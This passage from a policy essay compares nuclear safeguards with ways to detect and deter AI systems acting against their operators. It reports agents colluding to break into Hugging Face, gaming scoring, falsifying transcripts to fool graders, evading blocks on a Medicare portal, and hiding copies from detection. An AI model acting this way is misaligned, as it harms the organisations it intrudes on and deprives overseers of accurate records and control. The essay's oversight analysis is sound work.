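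The benefit of algorithmic progress may also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scale. If so, someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the headline rates of progress suggest. The evidence is partly extrapolation, and it does not rule out a new method that helps developers with little compute.

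Regulators can revise a compute threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's without a new law, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute. But each reduction brings more ordinary computing under control. Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, whereas the IAEA has never had to restrict research to prevent a fall in the critical mass of plutonium.

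There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest models, but not if it is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

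Training compute also doesn't account for capability gained after the original training run. A developer can let the model work longer on each problem, or use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Further training can also make a model more capable, and typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

### Measuring ability instead

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise stronger protection once a model reaches a capability threshold. A threshold might be the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon or to automate AI research. Gomes notes that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled during 2025.

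Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold, which is closer to the danger than a count of operations. They settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only once the weights exist, and by then nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. An SQ, by contrast, lets inspectors raise the alarm before the material becomes a bomb.

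Two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium add up to one SQ, but there is no accepted way to add together two models' abilities as measured by tests. Unlike measuring plutonium, testing a model can also affect the result. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem.

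### How good is the comparison with uranium?

Sastry and colleagues see nuclear accounting as proof that governments can track a valuable and dangerous technology worldwide. They say it and other controls have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Compute suits such controls because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity, and because governments can restrict chip sales. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a rough estimate that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost about as much as IAEA verification, or less.

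Chips are not radioactive, so the detectors that can find uranium at a port cannot find them. Power consumption can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari points out that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. A small cluster is much harder to spot, and model weights on a portable drive emit nothing.

The lack of a known dangerous amount is the more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they call their own thresholds guesses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control even to systems far below superhuman ability. In the nuclear case, the critics wanted to cut 8 kg of plutonium to 1 kg, a factor of eight. The proposed thresholds for strict treatment of AI models range from 10^24 to 10^26 operations,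 a factor of a hundred, and no experiment can settle which is right. They differ partly because one is meant to trigger a ban and the others extra duties, but none of them is based on anything like a critical mass.

Chip accounts are also poorly suited to loss of control because, like nuclear safeguards, they are meant to catch a government or company that hides something. In the case of the maintenance system, the company has hidden nothing, since all its chips are in the register and it has started no forbidden training run. Chip accounts might have prevented someone from training such a system, and they could reduce the number of places where the escaped copy can run. But under the draft treaty, the copy could still run on 16 H100s that nobody had to declare.

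## Could inspectors detect in time an AI system acting against its operators?

Suppose an AI system that maintains a company's computers copies itself to a rented server. An inspector could expect the company's help, because the company is the victim. The company could hand over its records, let its engineers answer questions and switch off its machines the same day. The IAEA cannot count on such help from a state that is cheating. But the AI system works inside the company's computers, and may be able to alter the records the inspector needs.

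Nuclear accountancy makes four assumptions that look different with such a suspect:

| Assumption | Plutonium in a store | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| If something leaves, it is missing from where it was | Holds | Fails, because a copy leaves the original behind |
| Inspectors know how large their errors are | Holds for pure material | Fails so far, because nobody knows what share of unauthorised acts a review finds |
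| The thing is the same whether or not anyone checks it | Holds | Doubtful, because a model may act differently in a test |
| Inspectors have some data the suspect cannot alter | Holds if they have seals and their own instruments | Can hold, if the operator keeps records out of the system's reach |

Unalterable data may be easier to get than in the nuclear case, since here the operator wants to catch the suspect too.

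But inspectors cannot rely entirely on the operator's help, because it has a reputation to protect. Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, writes that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its AI systems had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. This resembles the case of ministers who hide a plutonium theft to avoid a scandal.

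### Three alerts at OpenAI

The best evidence on detection comes from July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses computer tools to carry out a task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

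METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which no human had ordered. Many had impossible tasks, and their written reasoning shows that they were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

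OpenAI's technical report and a shorter company account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, and they decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that someone has taken over an internal server, and they take it offline |
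| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A third alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Its monitoring had raised two alarms before the attack, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Similarly, the data on the leak at Thorp were available long before anyone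 drew the right conclusion from them.

Luck also played a part in the discovery. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert two days later was about agents attacking OpenAI's own network. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its connection to the Hugging Face attack, although Hugging Face had also found traces that pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, acted fastest, cutting the attackers off on 13 July, apparently before it knew whose they were.

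### Seven hundred insiders

Protection against insiders looks like a closer model for detecting such a system than IAEA safeguards do. Like an insider, the agent has authorised access and uses it for something the operator forbids. The operator's staff can also stop a program at once. Some of the insider rules for nuclear plants apply easily to AI agents, such as limiting each person's access to what the job requires. OpenAI instead gave many agents the same login to a shared server and withdrew it only after the outage in July.

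An AI company can also read the reasoning a system wrote down before each step, whereas an employer has no comparable record of what its staff were thinking. METR found that agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify this reasoning, which described their plans quite openly. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but the company reached this view afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

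The comparison does not hold for numbers, because nuclear plants mostly prepare for one or two insiders, whereas OpenAI had hundreds of agents working together. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. They joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own test to gather information for the rest.

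A two-person rule is of little use if the second "person" is a copy of the same model and joins in the misbehavior nine times out of ten. The second check would have to come from a human or from a system with different tendencies, and neither could have contact with the agents being watched. OpenAI's report similarly concludes that companies need several independent controls, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest.

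The insider model also depends on the employer wanting the truth to come out. According to Nolan, employees in the German case knew something the public did not. So an outside inspector would still be useful, even if the company's own staff are better placed to catch the agents.

### Falsified transcripts

The main record of what an agent has done is its transcript, a log of its reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Investigators at METR had about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had tampered with at least 96 of them, or roughly 7 per cent, for instance by making the log show a different command from the one they had run.

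All the tampering that METR found was small in scale, and most of it looked like testing. The agents had to prepare it in ways that were visible in the transcript, and by 13 July they had found no way to erase what the transcript already contained. But METR searched for tampering with AI tools, which missed some cases its staff knew about. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat higher, and it cannot rule out more sophisticated falsification.

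Agents that can alter the records used to monitor them pose the same problem as an operator who can change both the ledger and the inspectors' readings. The remedy is similar, in that someone has to keep a second record on a system the agents cannot reach. This safeguard was less secure at OpenAI than it may sound, because by 19 July agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters.

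### Does the system know it is a test?

Random sampling works for cans of plutonium because the cans do not react to being measured. Testing works the same way for an AI system only if the system behaves in tests as it would in real use.

Suppose a system does something forbidden in a fraction r of its real tasks, recognises a fraction a of all tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The chance that n tests reveal the problem is

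P = 1 − (1 − r(1 − a))^n

If an AI system misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and never recognises a test, 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and if it recognises 99 per cent, to 3 per cent. Inspectors could restore the 95 per cent chance against a system that recognises 90 per cent of tests by running 30,000 of them, but no number of tests would expose a system that recognised them all.

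The incidents of 2026 provide some figures on how models respond to tests, though not from controlled experiments. METR ran an AI classifier over the agents' transcripts and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, or about 50 per cent under looser criteria. The agents had read a paper on the test and expected a grader to review their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Most of them already had the answer they needed, and OpenAI's version of the test did not include the review they were trying to deceive.

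Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Six test runs were involved:

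| Model | Runs | What it did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real and carried on, in two runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

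One reason Mythos 5 gave for thinking the environment was staged was that the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three isolated incidents do not amount to a proper comparison. The incidents do show that recognising the environment is real is not enough to make a model stop, since Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and continued each time.

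Rost compares the IAEA with five arrangements for overseeing AI, from American sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary promises. He finds that forced disclosure would largely end the secrecy around simple systems but not the opacity of the most capable ones. He acknowledges that he rated the cases alone and that the most capable systems happen to be overseen by the weakest institutions. The July attack is partial evidence against his finding about the most capable systems, because METR learned a great deal from transcripts that OpenAI handed over. METR could do this only because the agents had not altered the record of their reasoning.

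Inspectors can partly avoid the problem of recognition by reading records of what a system has already done instead of staging a new test. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 old test runs. By the sampling formula for plutonium cans, an inspector picking runs at random would have had to read about 45,000 for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six runs involved. But a computer can read every transcript, whereas no one can check every can of plutonium. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

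An inspector short of time could also concentrate on the tasks most likely to cause trouble. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What would a treaty's inspectors record?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to catch a state that breaks the agreement, rather than an AI system acting against its operators. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They divide verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing at known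 or hidden data centres.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could eventually expose a state's cheating. They would do less well against the agents of July 2026:

| Layer | What it would record | Would it have revealed the attack on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of the work each chip did | Only if someone also examined what the agents were doing |
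| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Probably not, because the attack went out over the internet |
| Sensors | Power use and similar signs, compared with declared work | No, because OpenAI had started the work itself |
| Whistleblowers | What staff report | Possibly, since staff had seen warning signs |
| Interviews | What staff say when asked | Possibly, if inspectors had asked in June |
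| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and the like | Possibly, by noticing the attack from outside |

The last column is an inference from the published account of the attack, because Baker and colleagues wrote before it happened. All the computing in July was declared, in their sense. OpenAI had launched the tests on its own chips, and the agents planned the attack with computing power allotted to them for the tests. An inspector comparing electricity use with the declared work would have found nothing wrong.

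The technical layers could still help investigators afterwards, because chips that logged their own work in a form the agents could not alter would provide a record to compare with a falsified transcript. But Baker and colleagues say these layers still need substantial research before they would be hard to get around. Their proposals also cover only thousands of chips running for months, so they would not cover an escaped copy on sixteen chips.

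The layers that rely on people are the least technical and, according to the paper, the closest to ready. They also fit the 2026 cases well, because someone at OpenAI already knew something in late May, and employees in the German case reportedly knew for weeks.

The 2026 security standard for model weights recommends recording outbound traffic, which would be more relevant to an agent's unauthorised acts than recording traffic between chips. But the measure was not designed for this purpose. A limit on outbound traffic low enough to stop a terabyte of weights from leaving could still let through the few lines of text needed to break into another company's server.

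On-site inspection has had one real trial. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They received no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators could not run the model that had led the attack, and assessing the quality of OpenAI's own detection was outside their remit. They acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they had in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

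They published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Such a visit can establish what happened, but it is too slow to interrupt an attack.

### How fast would detection have to be?

The other known cases took much longer to come to light than the attack on Hugging Face:

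| Case | Date of the act | What ended the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| First Anthropic intrusion | April | Anthropic found it on 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | OpenAI apologised in September | At least 75 days |

Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. It told its contractor and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing.

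In the Australian case, an agent was researching public spending on medicines. On 18 June, according to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to a government server. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among the files. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, OpenAI's agents had accessed four Australian government websites in all.

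On 15 October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, announced that several AI developers had reported similar intrusions in India. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the developers' agents had read personal data and confidential business records, and that none of the affected organisations had noticed. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* quotes an unnamed official who named Anthropic and OpenAI, and says that the developers found every case in internal reviews. The known cases therefore come mostly from companies that looked for intrusions and chose to report them. Nobody knows how many other cases there are, and the IAEA has the same problem with undeclared plants.

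The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and the break-in came on 11 July. Those roughly three days are the nearest equivalent of conversion time, and both detection and response have to fit within them. OpenAI took twelve days to make the connection. It halted the test quickly, but did not shut down the family of models behind the attack until 23 July, and found one more version running on 29 July.

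A one-day goal for detecting unauthorised internet access would have been useful, since it would have left two days to stop the tests. The same goal would have been too slow for the attack itself, because according to METR's timeline the agents found their first way into Hugging Face early on 11 July and ran their own commands on its servers that afternoon.

Even a goal of detecting the act within a few hours would not have helped in the Mythos 5 case. The model put a malicious program on a public software site, which removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had run it. A model's weights can leave a data centre even faster. A system has to block acts this fast automatically, because no person would read the alert in time.

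Automatic blocking can also stop legitimate runs. Suppose a monitor caught all six bad runs among Anthropic's 141,006 and wrongly stopped one in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise about 141 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms every day may start to dismiss them all, as the guards at Y-12 apparently did.

Slower detection still has some value, because victims can change their passwords and fix the security flaw. Cert-In saw agents find and use the same exposed credential in separate operations, and a timely warning might have prevented the repeated use.

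For warnings that a person has to judge, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government-run AI project set up a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence uses for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper also proposes a protected way for technical staff to dissent. At OpenAI, a faster channel might have carried the sightings of late May to the people who dealt with the outage in July. It would not have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call looked at what the agents were doing and did not think it was an emergency.

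## Who would be deterred and held to account for an AI system's acts?

A fast alert may stop one attack, but it deters later ones only if somebody expects to be punished if caught. In the inspection game, a state complies if the chance of detection is above G/(G + S), where G is its gain from cheating and S is its loss if caught. Putting an AI system in the state's place assumes that the system wants something, that a penalty can take it away, and that the system expects to be detected.

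If nothing the operators can do counts as a loss for the system, S is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent. The system would then be no worse off for trying, even if inspectors detected every attempt.

### What could an AI system lose?

A system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. Its operator can switch it off or retrain it the same day, without waiting for the Security Council. In principle, then, either step can serve as a penalty, and a much quicker one than any that a cheating state faces.

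The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took penalties into account, since some tampered with their transcripts to avoid disqualification. The threat led them to try to hide their cheating rather than stop. Governments with secret enrichment plants have reacted the same way, so the agents' behavior is weak evidence that AI systems cannot be deterred.

Other evidence from that year is less encouraging. Some of the agents put their own test results at risk to help the others, so a penalty on one agent might not have changed what it did. A penalty is also unlikely to deter a system that mistakes a real attack for a simulation, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did, however likely it is to be caught.

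Copying changes the arithmetic too. Suppose a system wants some version of itself to keep running and makes ten copies, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that they find all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The government in the earlier example complied once the chance of detection passed 60 per cent, so a 90 per cent chance would easily deter it. A system with the same stakes would face only a 35 per cent chance of losing every copy, so it would go ahead.

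These calculations require a value for S, which nobody can supply for an AI system. Diplomats can at least guess that a government wants to stay in office and sell its oil, but developers have no comparable knowledge of what their systems value, and the next round of training may change those values. Retraining is also an odd penalty, because it alters the system instead of giving it a reason to behave.

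In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that ordinary deterrence fails against terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. An AI system might resemble either. Deterrence could work on some systems in some situations, but it would be reckless to rely on it.

### The companies and governments behind it

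An AI company has revenue to lose and managers whom a court can punish. It also makes the choices that lead to incidents, such as when to switch off safeguards, how many people read the alerts, and whether to tell the victims. A regulator can penalise bad choices without any theory of the AI system's goals.

Companies often reply that competition leaves them no choice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, rejected this argument before the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Dario Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were "bigger than any one company".

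Both claims can be right. A company is free to slow down, but if it does so alone, it may lose customers to a less careful rival. In the inspection game, a loss from complying makes cheating harder to deter. A penalty that applied to all companies would reduce that loss as well as punishing carelessness.

For governments, Petrie and colleagues have a simple model of when an agreement to limit AI would last. It is stable if detection is quick enough that a country breaking the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. Both sides must also put the risk of catastrophe without an agreement at 10 per cent or more, and neither may think that winning is over 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A rough calculation shows how these figures fit together. Let the agreement be worth 1 to a government, and let losing the race or a catastrophe be worth 0. Breaking the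 agreement is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as keeping it. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60 per cent, breaking it would be worth only 0.81. But to a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, it would be worth 1.11 even at the original odds.

The danger of the race serves as a penalty that no court or council has to impose, but it deters only governments that believe in the danger. President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen in November 2026, though he said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

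AI companies currently have little to fear from regulators. Rost rates their voluntary safety promises as failing on accountability because no outside body can demand a justification or impose a penalty. He cites, among other examples, OpenAI's 2024 decision to dissolve its team for controlling superhuman AI. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this had stalled in Congress. California requires incident reports, but Rost notes that its law gives the state no power over whether a company may release a model. Gomes points out that in Europe, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for it under the revised product liability directive. This liability does not extend to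 people who misuse a model without selling anything.

Penalties for incidents can backfire if hiding one is safe. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company D, and that if it says nothing, the truth comes out with probability q and costs it F. It does better by reporting only if

D < q × F

If a company loses 2 by reporting an incident and half of all hidden incidents come out, it must lose more than 4 when a hidden incident is exposed for reporting to be the better choice. If only one in five comes out, it must lose more than 10. A regulator that wants reports should therefore keep the losses low for companies that come forward and punish concealment much more heavily. OpenAI kept quiet about the hijacked German wiki site until Reuters reported it, which suggests that the company expected to lose less by staying silent.

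### "The AI did it"

Before anyone can impose a penalty, investigators have to work out whether the system took its own course, followed an instruction, or got loose through carelessness. All the obvious kinds of evidence can mislead:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own course | Its written reasoning contains the plan, and nobody asked for it | Someone may have trained the system to act this way |
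| An instruction | An order in the system's input or in staff messages | The operator may have deleted it, or an outsider may have planted it |
| Carelessness | Ignored alerts, shared logins, missing safeguards | An operator that wanted the attack could leave the door open on purpose |

The explanations also overlap. No human ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and let the tests resume after two alerts, so blaming only the agents would understate the company's responsibility.

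A government could exploit this uncertainty. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers broke down a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, although they could reach the model only through its developer's retraining service. An intelligence agency could presumably do much more. If it trained a system to attack a rival's computers at every opportunity, the transcript of the attack would contain no order, and the government could call the attack a regrettable accident.

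Pakistan also called Khan's centrifuge sales unauthorised, and Khan confessed on television. An AI system's confession would be very weak evidence that it had acted without its operator's authorisation, because the operator could have trained it to confess.

The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. If a system really escapes from an American laboratory and damages a Chinese power station, Beijing has to decide quickly whether to believe Washington's denial. The denial would be more credible if it were backed by records that the United States could not have edited. Even these records would not settle everything because, as Petrie and colleagues observe, a chip that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

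### A rule that leaves out motive

Nuclear safeguards avoid part of this problem because they cover diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove a motive. A similar rule for AI would make each operator answerable for every unauthorised act by a system it runs, and each government answerable for the operators on its territory. They would have to report the act by a deadline, hand over the records and stop the system. Failing to do so would be a breach, whether a person or an AI system had planned the act.

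Under such a rule, "the AI did it" would be no defence. The rule would also suit the cases of 2026, in which the companies' duty to control their systems was much clearer than the systems' motives. Governments could still treat a deliberate attack more severely if they had proof of one.

Even under the rule, someone would have to trace an AI attack to an operator. Plutonium goes missing from a particular store with a known owner, but an AI attack may come from a rented server in a third country. If the system is an escaped copy, or if anyone can download its weights, there may be no operator in the ordinary sense. The developer is the obvious one to hold responsible for an escape, but making developers answer for every user of a downloadable model would come close to banning such models.

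The IAEA's Board can report a state over uncertainty alone, and this standard would also be too strict if applied unchanged to AI. Nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone, so every large developer would be permanently under suspicion. An AI rule would have to start from an observed act, so it would do nothing about a system that had escaped but had not been seen to act.

### Prevention by training and by hardware

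Where the threat of punishment does not deter an AI system, its harmful acts have to be prevented by other means. One method is to train the system so that it is not disposed to act against its operators. Like the intrinsic features of a nuclear plant, this protection can be undone. A state can rebuild its plant, and a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, according to British government tests that Gomes cites.

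That weakness matters most when the operator is the adversary. An honest company does not want to remove the safeguards, but it cannot tell whether they work. Hastings-Woodhouse reports little scientific agreement on how hard it is to make very capable systems behave as intended. She quotes Anthropic's view that the answer could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". She lists systems that chase a score instead of doing the task as one sign that it is hard, and the July agents are a fairly good example.

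The other method is to build limits into the chips. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", that would monitor everything going in or out. It could sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. It could also enforce rules, such as halting a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses to destroy the chip. The chip would also stop working unless its owner installed an update every few months, which would let the countries in charge change the rules.

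Encryption would be the most useful of these rules against an escaping system. Weights could leave the enclosure only in a form that other approved devices could decrypt, so the rented server to which the maintenance system copied itself could not run the copy. This would close a gap in the proposed chip registers, under which a copy could run on sixteen undeclared chips. Encryption would also work whether or not the system feared being caught.

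It would have done less to stop the July attack, in which no weights had to leave OpenAI's chips.

The scheme would also take years to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to rely partly on locks, seals and cameras, much as the IAEA does. They concede that the limits would cover only the largest AI projects, because some people will always have other chips. Nobody yet knows how to build tests that a model cannot deliberately fail. Countries that make their own chips could leave the scheme by producing them without the enclosure, and China is already trying to replace American chips. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentions a "paucity of orders" from China for the best Nvidia chips it may buy, but thinks the Chinese are many years behind.

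Such power over the world's computers would be dangerous in itself. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that AI could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of it, or a few people could use it to rule over everyone else. Hardware limits might reduce the first risk but increase the second. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve each rule, which seems necessary but makes it hard to respond quickly to a new threat.

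### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. The agency would inspect systems above some threshold of ability or computing power, require audits and restrict the systems' use. Baker wrote in a study of nuclear arms control that year that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been, if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a partial system that they could extend quickly. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the IAEA might not be the best model.

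By 2026 the disagreement had shifted to what inspectors could know. Rost points out that someone testing an AI system's abilities may need to be as capable as the system, whereas a nuclear inspector counting centrifuges faces no such requirement. Tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. He argues that an agency that copied the IAEA without solving this problem would have the institution but lack the knowledge that makes it work. Gomes still favours an international body that would do a similar job using records from the chips.

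Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These requests are more modest than an inspectorate. France wanted an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed any global regulatory body. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

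Even with American support, the nuclear model would fit AI badly, because it concentrates on countries without nuclear weapons. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Both countries can veto Security Council sanctions, and in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only three facilities across the two countries. An AI agency with the same exemptions would leave out about 90 per cent of that computing power.

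Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union looks like a better precedent. The two sides checked each other directly, and either could respond to cheating without asking the Security Council. Two rivals that each fear losing the race have more reason to inspect each other closely than an agency that depends on both for money and access. But their rivalry also makes each unwilling to let the other inspect it.

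### A one-page accord and a hotline

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is a page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls that keep models from hacking or entering other systems by accident, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The first layer is aimed at incidents like those of that summer.

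The signatories did not agree on a common testing method, and the government does not appoint an auditor. Lee and Hedlin add that companies are not required to report problems to a regulator. The accord may improve how companies check themselves, but it does little to change the consequences for a company that fails a check or doesn't report a problem. Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. Permanent evaluators could catch far more than investigators who visit for six days, but these promises, like the accord, are voluntary.

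Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027. Lee and Hedlin write that the force is developing ways for the government to receive reports of AI incidents. They add that it is not a regulator and that others would have to make its recommendations binding. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, and its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

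The United States and China have also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American officials announced the plan around Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

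When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, planned to hold the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, United Daily News reports.

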